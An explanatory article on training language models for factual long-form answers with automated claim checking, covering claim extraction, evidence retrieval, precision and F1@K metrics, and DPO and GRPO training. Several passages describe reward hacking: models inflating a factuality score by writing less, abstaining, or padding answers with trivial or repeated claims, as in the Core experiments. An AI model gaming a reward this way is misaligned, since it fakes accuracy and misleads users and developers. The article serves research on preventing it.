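# Training language models for factual long-form answers with automated claim checking

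## Why long answers contain false statements, and what automated feedback is meant to change

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible continuations. When a user asks for a biography or an account of a disease, the model usually returns several fluent paragraphs that mix true and false statements in the same tone. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Definitions vary across studies, but in the broad sense a hallucination is a statement presented by a model as fact that is false or unsupported by the evidence.

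Since 2023, several research groups have tried to reduce hallucinations in long answers with a further round of training. A second model splits an answer into single statements, and an automated procedure looks for evidence on each one. The answer's score is the share of statements that the evidence supports. A training algorithm then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this factuality training or factuality alignment. The base model is the model before factuality training, whatever other training it had already received.

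### One biography, from text to training signal

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) includes a short biography of the musician Yo-Yo Ma written by a language model. According to the biography, Ma was born in Paris in 1951, is a renowned flutist who works across many genres, has performed at venues like the Sydney Opera House, made numerous bestselling albums with the violinist Lang Lang, and began his career at the age of ten. The birthplace is correct, but Ma was born in 1955, plays the cello, and was performing in public well before he was ten, and Lang Lang is a pianist.

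The first step is to split the text into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked separately. Many papers call them "atomic facts". Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step. The first two claims it extracted, both from the same half of a sentence, were that Ma was born in 1951, which is false, and that he was born in Paris, which is true. Splitting the full text might give eight claims: year of birth, place of birth, instrument, range of genres, the opera house, Lang Lang's instrument, the joint albums and the starting age.

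The next step is to find evidence, such as Ma's Wikipedia article. It supports the claims about place of birth and range of genres. The claim about the opera house is plausible, but an automated system that reads only this article may find no mention of it and label it unsupported. The label records whether the evidence backs the claim, which is different from whether the claim is true. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for this kind of scoring, deliberately tests whether a source that readers trust backs a claim, because sources can conflict. The checker is the whole system that extracts claims, finds evidence and labels each claim, and a supported claim is one that the checker judges the evidence to back.

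This biography has eight claims, two of them supported, so it scores 0.25. If the same model, given the same prompt again, writes a plainer version with six claims, five of them supported, that version scores 0.83. Some training algorithms can use the two texts directly as a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Others use the scores themselves as a factuality reward, a quantity computed from the checker's labels that training tries to raise.

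### Precision, detail and F1@K

The score in the example is factual precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the number of all claims T. Precision has an obvious weakness, which Min and colleagues point out themselves: a model can raise it by writing less. It can also raise it through abstention, that is, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, since FACTSCORE averages only over the prompts that a model does answer. (A hedge is milder: it states the claim, but in words that carry less than full confidence.)

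Researchers therefore report a second quantity, the detail level, which is simply S. Some fold the two into one. True recall would need a list of everything a good answer should contain, and for most questions nobody has such a list. The workaround is a fixed target K. Recall then equals S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R). Take a long answer and a terse one, with K set to 20:

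| | Long answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| All claims (T) | 30 | 5 |
| Supported claims (S), the detail level | 18 | 5 |
| Factual precision | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| F1@20 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The terse answer ranks first on precision but behind the long one on F1@20. F1 depends a good deal on the choice of K. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used 20 for one set of prompts and 19 for another, the median claim counts in an earlier pool of answers, while one of the methods they re-examined uses 100. At K = 100, the same long answer's F1 drops to 0.28. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, regard K as semi-arbitrary and report the detail level directly.

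None of the three measures accounts for relevance. A filler claim, one that is true but does not help answer the question, counts as much as the fact the user wanted.

### Where the false claims come from

Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, rewards resemblance to that text. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Tian and colleagues use the question of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace to show why this does not always favour truth. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably have a much lower loss. As an invented example, suppose the text reads "in Paris,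 France". If the first model gave that wording one chance in 100,000, its loss is about 11.5, and if the second gave it one chance in 100, its loss is about 4.6. Pre-training therefore favours the second model, even though its answers are sampled from a distribution that includes wrong places.

False statements are most common on subjects that the training text barely covered. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people described became more obscure. Precision also fell towards the end of an answer in all three systems they studied. They suggest that well-documented facts such as nationality and profession tend to come first, and that early errors lead to later ones. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

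Newer models share this weakness with the 2023 systems. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked recent models about little-cited papers and obscure artworks, as well as made-up ones. The models tended to abstain on the made-up items and guess about the obscure real ones, perhaps because the training data contains a little information about the real items, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

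The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six widely used open models on more than 60,000 plausible but non-existent terms and names, and counted every answer that did not abstain as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 16.2% when models were asked whether the term or name existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. So a model can have a usable signal that it doesn't know a term and still define it when the question assumes the term exists. Factuality training relies largely on the hope that such signals exist and that feedback can teach the model to use them when it writes.

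After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, so it is still learning by imitation, but from better text. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on facts the model had not learned in pre-training made hallucination more likely. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to state specific details faster than it learns the facts themselves.

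The next stage is preference training, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. A person who compares two long biographies is unlikely to look up thirty claims in each. Length, fluency and a confident tone are easier to notice than errors, so the reward can shift towards those qualities. This explanation rests mostly on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement, though Amatya and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that RLHF can lower factuality. Benchmarks add to the pressure because most rank models by accuracy, which, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues, favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

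### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer that the user sees. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can confirm the result. In the models of early 2025, the extra thinking did not make long answers more accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of long-form questions, and the reasoning models did worse on all six. Average factual precision was 44.7% for DeepSeek R1 against 55.0% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3, and 38.3% for QwQ 32B against 51.4% for the non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ produced more supported claims per answer than Qwen (27.3 against 21.9), but R1 produced fewer than V3 (27.0 against 30.7). The researchers hypothesize that training aimed at mathematics and code neglected factuality.

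The same comparison is relevant to preference training because overall preference and factual precision favoured different models, though the preferences came from a model rather than human raters. When GPT-4o judged the overall quality of the answers, it preferred QwQ to Qwen 2.5 in 68.0% of cases and R1 to V3 in 55.0%. QwQ's extra detail may explain the first result, but detail cannot explain the second, because R1 was both less precise and less detailed than V3.

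By 2026, models no longer generally showed this gap. Fan and colleagues tested models in conversations on law, research, medicine and coding that required them to cite their sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source was wrong or did not support it. For code, a single invented package or function made the whole response count as a hallucination. This test is stricter than plain factual precision, so its rates cannot be compared with the figures above, but they can be compared with each other to see the effect of thinking. With thinking switched on, GPT-5.2's average rate fell from 58.8% to 53.8% and GPT-5's from 71.8% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's barely changed, going from 75.8% to 76.8%. More thinking did not reliably lower the rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

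Wider comparisons also show that the effect depends on the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) covers 30 pairs of the same model with and without thinking. Factual accuracy rose with thinking in 18 pairs. The average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 percentage points, and individual results ranged from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. Some of the losses probably reflect more refusals rather than more errors.

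Two studies of how reasoning affects recall help explain the spread. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but fails to produce directly, and far fewer of those it never stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also find that reasoning unlocks stored facts, but that a false fact in the chain of thought makes a false final answer more likely. These results concern short questions, and a long answer gives both effects many more chances to occur.

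Jung and Gonen, however, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in most others when they asked about non-existent things. But they did not compare matched pairs of models, and the one model they ran at two levels of effort, GPT-OSS-20B, hallucinated less at the higher level. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the question as unsettled and suggests that combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning may reduce hallucination, while using either alone may increase it. The poor results of early 2025 therefore seem to come from how developers trained those models, and efforts to remove the fault through training rest on the same assumption.

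### What it costs to have people check

The direct remedy would be to pay people to check answers and to train on their verdicts. Tian and colleagues, citing Min and colleagues, report that checking takes about 9 minutes per biography and costs about $2,000 for 505 biographies. They refer to professional fact-checkers, but Min and colleagues describe freelancers hired through Upwork at $15 to $25 an hour. Min and colleagues give a cost of $4 per biography, which is consistent with the $2,000 total. The 505 biographies were written by three systems about 183 people, excluding prompts that a system declined.

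That cost is affordable for an evaluation, but training requires checking far more answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a small model on roughly 3,900 prompts with four newly generated answers to each, close to 16,000 answers in total. At the rates above, people would need about 2,350 hours and about $63,000 to check them, and the training run would have to wait while they did. The automated checker took less than five seconds per answer.

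Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are also relatively easy to check. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check ten answers to research questions, containing a little over 120 claims, and this took around ten hours because the annotators first had to understand the papers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say their study has no human validation because of the $4 price of human checking, so both the training signal and the reported gain rely on automated checking.

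### How a score changes a model

An algorithm that raises a reward will raise it by whatever route is open, including quirks of the checker. Raising the reward without the improvement it was meant to measure is reward hacking. The usual brake is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and r(x, y) for the reward. Training then maximises the average of

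$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model made before this stage. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the answer keeps its full reward. The more the trained model has raised an answer's probability above the reference, the larger the penalty, which is scaled by β. A higher β keeps the model closer to where it began, which leaves less room for both improvement and reward hacking. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for a smaller one.

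Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies this idea to a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Write d(y) for the logarithm in the formula above, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer y. For a preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>l</sub>, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

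where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the model equals its reference, both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The algorithm never learns why one answer is better. If the preferred answers also tend to be shorter, because they leave out false claims, brevity is as good a lesson as accuracy.

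Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt the current model writes a group of fresh answers, the checker scores them, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Suppose four answers to a prompt receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The algorithm makes the tokens of the last two answers more likely and those of the first two less likely, and it limits the size of each step. If all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Some versions, including the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use,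 don't divide by the standard deviation.

In practice, DPO and GRPO differ most in when the checker runs. With DPO, it can score all the answers before training, but the preference pairs then come from an older version of the model and match its current answers less well as training goes on. GRPO always learns from the model's current answers, so it needs a checker fast enough to run inside the training loop.

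### Documents during training, none at answer time

In factuality training, only the checker reads documents, whereas in retrieval at answer time, a system searches the web or a database for each question and gives the results to the model. Chen, Asai and colleagues, for instance, stored up to ten web pages per training prompt in advance and checked the model's answers against them. After training, the model answers from its weights alone. During training, it receives a score that ranks one answer above another but seldom reveals the correct fact. The training can therefore be expected to improve how the model selects claims more than it adds knowledge, so that answers include more of the claims the model has stored reliably and fewer of the others.

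Retrieval can supply missing facts. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search mostly fixed the citations. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search is also not always available. Jung and Gonen list privacy and safety rules, scarce resources and languages with little web coverage among the obstacles, and note that the restricted settings are often those where the most is at stake, such as health and national security.

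## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A checker judges only the claims it receives, so the score depends partly on how a system splits an answer. Min and colleagues score claims rather than sentences because many sentences mix true and false details. Annotators who label whole sentences must either use a label such as "partly supported", on which they tend to disagree, or fail a sentence for one wrong date. Each claim is meant to convey one piece of information. Min and colleagues counted an average of 26 claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 35 in one by ChatGPT and 41 in one by the search-based PerplexityAI. Their definition does not specify how much information makes one piece, and later designs define it differently.

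### From sentences to standalone claims

Extraction usually starts with a program that splits the answer into sentences. This works poorly on bulleted lists, because an item often makes sense only with the line above the list. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of something a particular company has done.

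Next, a language model is given a sentence, instructions and a few worked examples, and writes out the claims. In FACTSCORE, the model is given the sentence without its neighbours and extracts every claim in it. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it produces the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't name the actor. FACTSCORE can still check this claim because it checks every claim against one known Wikipedia article, but a system that searches the web for each claim would need the name.

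SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) searches the web, so it adds two steps. After extracting claims with FACTSCORE's worked examples, it has a model rewrite each claim to replace pronouns and vague references, then decide whether the claim is relevant to the question. In *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer ran the relevance check on five texts with 211 claims. It removed 11% of the claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, one question asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, and the check discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer had given as an example.

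Five texts are a small sample, and omitting the relevance check can also distort the results. VERISCORE has no such check, and when Amatya and colleagues filtered irrelevant claims out of their evaluation, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

VERISCORE replaces SAFE's sequence of steps with a single pass. Along with each sentence, the model receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can resolve references as it extracts claims. It extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with the modifiers, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The instructions exclude opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal stories. In text written by GPT-4, VERISCORE extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from fiction.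 Three raters compared its claims with those from SAFE's first two steps on 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements.

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, treats ambiguity as a separate problem. It first removes unverifiable content. In a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes the adjective and keeps the number. It then looks for sentences with more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies saw both advances or that each saw one. If the question and the surrounding sentences do not show which reading is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. Otherwise it splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in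 "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson ran several claim extraction methods, all with GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. To measure coverage, they had a model break each sentence into details, label each detail as verifiable or not, and check whether the extracted claims included it.

| | SAFE | VERISCORE | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
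| Claims tested | 22,786 | 7,420 | 12,406 |
| Claims that follow from the text | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Verifiable details covered | 87.4% | 56.1% | 87.6% |
| Unverifiable details left out | 26.2% | 96.9% | 88.8% |

SAFE extracted about three times as many claims as VERISCORE from the same answers. Many of SAFE's extra claims came from opinions and generalities, but VERISCORE also missed over 40% of the verifiable details. Those details are never checked, so a model trained on the resulting score could get them wrong without being penalized. The raters who preferred VERISCORE were choosing between two lists, so they may have favored its cleaner list despite the missing details.

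Claimify looks like the best compromise, though its designers also designed the test and used only one dataset. Even people need training to agree on what counts as a factual claim. The annotators who labelled the Copilot sentences began with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and reached 0.72 after two practice rounds.

Extraction can also change what the answer said. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitter that replaces a wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty with the correct one, so the checker approves a claim the answer never made. This seems rare with recent models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that readers could not understand without the surrounding text.

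The last step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are uncommon and easy to find. Metropolitansky and Larson removed 452 from 73,681 claims. Some later papers that use VERISCORE, such as *MR-Align* (2025), also count claims only after removing duplicates. Claims that overlap without being identical are harder to handle.

VERISCORE is still widely used despite its gaps. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

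### One paragraph under two designs

Here is an invented answer to a question about Longwood House: "Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Napoleon lived there from 1815 until his death in 1825. The house stands on Saint Helena, a remote island in the South Atlantic. You should book well ahead." The year of Napoleon's death is wrong, since he died in 1821, but the other factual claims are correct.

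The table shows this answer split by hand, following SAFE's first two steps and then VERISCORE. SAFE's four claims for the opening sentence come from a list that Song and colleagues give as an example of excessive splitting. A tick marks a supported claim, and a cross marks an unsupported one.

| Sentence | SAFE, first two steps | VERISCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | Longwood House is a place ✓<br>Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum ✓<br>Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums ✗<br>Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world ✗ | Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum ✓ |
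| Napoleon | Napoleon lived at Longwood House ✓<br>Napoleon lived at Longwood House from 1815 ✓<br>Napoleon lived at Longwood House until his death ✓<br>Napoleon died in 1825 ✗ | Napoleon lived at Longwood House from 1815 until his death in 1825 ✗ |
| Location | Longwood House stands on Saint Helena ✓<br>Saint Helena is an island ✓<br>Saint Helena is remote ✓<br>Saint Helena is in the South Atlantic ✓ | Longwood House stands on Saint Helena ✓<br>Saint Helena is a remote island in the South Atlantic ✓ |
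| Booking | Visitors to Longwood House should book well ahead ✗ | No claim |
| Supported / all claims | 9 / 13 | 3 / 4 |
| Factual precision | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Either method can be the stricter one, depending on the answer. VERISCORE gives the higher precision here because it ignores the praise and the advice. Without the first and last sentences, SAFE gives the higher precision, with 7 of 8 claims supported (0.88) compared with 2 of 3 under VERISCORE (0.67). SAFE splits the text more finely, so the wrong date is averaged with more true claims about the same event.

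For training, how much an error lowers the score matters more than the score itself. Correcting the year raises precision from 0.69 to 0.77 under SAFE and from 0.75 to 1.00 under VERISCORE, so the same mistake lowers precision about three times as much under VERISCORE. The number of supported claims also differs, with nine under SAFE and three under VERISCORE, so a target K for F1@K suits only the extractor that researchers used to set it. These differences are in addition to any variation between repeated runs of a single extractor.

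### How much belongs in one claim

A very small claim can lose the context that made it true. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith has opposed regulation of healthcare, a checker that searches the web could reject the claim, even though the original sentence was accurate.

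They also measured how often missing context changes a verdict, by comparing the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included as much context as possible. When the evidence came from Google Search, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VERISCORE's and 12.5% of SAFE's, so more careful extraction has barely reduced the problem.

Lost context can also make a false claim look true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes the claim "she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about another athlete of that name could support the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. Adding her date of birth and club too would go too far, because a page could confirm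 everything else but fail to support the claim if it omitted her date of birth.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a claim to meet two conditions. It must mean the same on its own as it did in the answer, and of the wordings that do this, it should be the one that the most documents would support. To approximate this, GPT-4 Turbo first uses its stored knowledge to check whether several people share the name in question, then adds a distinguishing feature, such as profession, to the claim.

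They tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for unedited claims, 73.4% with SAFE's rewriting and 74.7% with the new method. A plain instruction to make each claim understandable on its own scored highest, at 76.2%. The argument for the new method is that it adds less to each claim. In a hand check of only 25 claims, 52% of its rewrites were both clear and minimal, compared with 24% of SAFE's and 16% of those from the plain instruction.

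Overloaded claims make errors harder to locate, because one wrong addition can make a claim false even when its main point is right. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett found that SAFE's rewriting added too much to 1.7% of claims, while the plain instruction added too much to 9.6%. At the higher rate, a biography with 30 claims would have about three overloaded ones.

Some statements can't be split without losing part of their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Such statements are more common outside biographies: the average claim had 7 words in a sample from FACTSCORE's biographies and 12 in a sample from GPT-4's answers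 to requests for simple explanations.

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and also the claim that California exists. They do not use the size of a claim as a quality criterion, both for this reason and because earlier studies found that smaller claims do not consistently improve fact-checking.

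Later designs often keep related details together. The extraction rules in *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misinformation, require the model to merge who, what, when and where into one claim. *TriQua* (2026) represents a claim as a base fact with optional qualifiers, which preserves the link between an event and its details.

The best claim size also depends on the model that checks the claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) summarises two projects that use reinforcement learning to fit the splitter to the checker. DyDecomp found that different checkers work best with claims of different sizes, and DAD improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. But a splitter that makes verdicts more accurate can still change how much each error lowers a factuality reward, as in the example of Napoleon's date of death.

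### Filtering out repeated and trivial claims

Splitting an answer into very small claims can also give credit for the same fact several times. From one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, a system may extract that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this role on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. If the last claim is true, so are the other three.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, place a filter between extraction and checking. For every claim c<sub>i</sub>, the filter sets x<sub>i</sub> to 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it, and looks for the selection that solves

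$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1 \text{ whenever } c_i \text{ entails } c_j \text{ or } c_j \text{ entails } c_i$$

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate language model decides whether this holds. A further constraint limits the number of selected claims that the original text does not entail.

The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the negative logarithm of the claim's probability, given statements that hold for almost any subject of the same kind, for instance that the person exists or is famous. A claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. For Collins, the filter would keep only the most specific claim.

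To test the Core filter, Jiang and colleagues trained two small models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated statements. Without Core, Mistral 7B's FACTSCORE was 54.0% for ordinary biographies, 83.0% for trivial ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. Core lowered these scores to 49.6%, 36.2% and 21.9%, respectively. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% for trivial biographies without Core and 0.68% with it.

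Core therefore closes a loophole that matters a lot when a model trains on the score. But it can also lower the scores of ordinary text. It reduced the precision of medical answers under SAFE from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels there is no way to tell which figure is more accurate. A high weight also means only that a claim is surprising, and a surprising claim may be irrelevant to the question. Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight by a model's yes-or-no judgement of relevance, but this is the kind of check that caused problems in SAFE.

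### What a list of claims leaves out

Even a complete list of accurate claims loses the order of the text and the connections it implies. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. In the paper's example, John and Marilyn have a fight and their relationship ends. If John had decided to leave before the fight, a sentence suggesting that the fight was the reason is misleading, even though it is literally compatible with the facts.

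Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark to test for this weakness. They started with 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story by adding the shuffled events one at a time, each as the next thing that happened. In one example, Mike is violent before the breakup and before Amy goes out with John, but the altered version makes the outing look like the trigger for his violence.

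Every summary has four altered versions, which differ in the share of event pairs that appear in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair in the wrong order, a share of 0.1. This is in the hardest band, which runs from 0.05 to 0.15. The easiest band runs from 0.80 to 0.90. When people checked 50 sets, at least 96% of the altered stories at every level differed in meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

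Evaluators are measured by AUC-ROC, the probability that an evaluator scores a correct text above an altered one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FACTSCORE, using GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.45%. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, reached 56.63%. The best existing method, at 64.23%, was to have GPT-4o-mini compare the whole summary with the source. A stronger model might do better at that comparison, but it could not fix FACTSCORE, which separates the events before checking them.

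Zheng and colleagues propose a fix called DoveScore. It separates events from timeless descriptions, checks both, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source. It multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order, so a wrong sequence lowers the result even if every event is correct. DoveScore reached 65.25%, almost 15 points above FACTSCORE but only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. At the hardest level, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini (57.87% against 58.57%). All the stories are machine-written, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary explanations mislead in this way.

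Omissions are harder still, because there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues give an example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision and covers her exclusion from the line of succession, but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. *RCMN* (2026), a classification of misleading public statements, lists selective presentation and unsupported inference as separate mechanisms. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines how facts disappear when several language models discuss a news story, adds that even when many facts survive, they can become misleading if caveats or counterevidence are lost.

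Weighting all claims equally makes the problem worse. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) used a model to remove or falsify the most important piece of information in an answer while changing as little else as possible. For questions with a single correct answer, the original responses contained 22.4 claims on average, compared with 16.9 when the key information was removed and 22.3 when it was falsified. A response without the key information still has perfect precision if all its remaining claims are true. If the falsified information appears in just one claim, the response that gives the wrong answer loses less than five percentage points of precision.

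## Checking claims against retrieved documents

After extracting the claims from an answer, the checker has to find text relevant to each one and decide whether the text supports it. One claim that VERISCORE extracted from an answer by GPT-4o reads "Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised until much later". VERISCORE sends this sentence to Google word for word, through a paid service called Serper, and receives up to ten results. It keeps each result's title, link and snippet (the line or two of text under the link) but does not open the pages. One snippet gave the date as 1962, six decades after other Australian women could vote. A language model, called the verifier, then reads the claim alongside all the results and, in this case, labels the claim supported.

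Song and colleagues label a claim supported only if the search results together support every part of it and no result contradicts any part. A claim is contradicted if a result contradicts at least one part of it. It is inconclusive if the results don't address some part or disagree about it. Lower-ranked results are less helpful. When annotators judged results individually, 35.6% of first results either supported or contradicted the claim, compared with 13.3% of tenth results.

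FACTSCORE checks each claim against one document, the subject's Wikipedia article. It splits the article into passages of up to 256 tokens and picks the five closest to the claim. The verifier receives these passages, the claim and the words "True or False?", and the label depends on whether it gives "True" or "False" the higher probability. Min and colleagues tried picking passages with keyword matching and two neural retrievers, and the results were within a point of each other.

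The verifier can misjudge a claim even when it has the right passage. It labeled the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as "supported", apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. One version of FACTSCORE therefore adds a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates from retrieved text how likely the hidden token is. This version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests.

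### Wikipedia, web search or stored pages

A single Wikipedia article is the cheapest source to check claims against, because a local copy is free to search, but it is also the narrowest. Tian and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its quality is high and fairly consistent. This limited their prompts to subjects with an article, and they used 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions.

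Articles also have gaps. Min and colleagues took 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists. Sometimes the fact is on a different Wikipedia page. The article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own article does not mention it. Wikipedia is also occasionally inconsistent. According to the text of Tim Fischer's article, he became ambassador to the Holy See in 2009, but a table gives the year as 2008.

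*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) widened the source to all of Wikipedia, using a copy from December 2021. Its retriever finds 20 candidate passages, and a second model keeps the best ten. The query is the user's instruction, so the system retrieves passages only once per answer. If the user asks for a brief history of coffee, the verifier checks every claim against the same ten passages, whether or not they cover the detail in question.

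Web search covers many more subjects, but a snippet provides little evidence. Song and colleagues read 80 claims with their search results. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia entries and often matched a snippet almost word for word. The search results usually didn't contradict the unsupported claims either. One was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and no snippet mentioned the two things together. Another was that Germany was maintaining its competitive edge, which a reader could only infer from a large number of documents. FaStFact, a pipeline that *ElementCheck* (2026) uses as a baseline, is meant to fix this by using longer chunks of the documents.

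Searches are cheap: at Serper's price of $0.75 per thousand queries, the 23 searches an answer might need cost 1.7 cents. Running the models can cost far more. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 answers with OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 per answer, not far below the $4 for a human check. Those answers were long, averaging 40 sentences, but the cost was high enough that they went on to fine-tune open models for the job.

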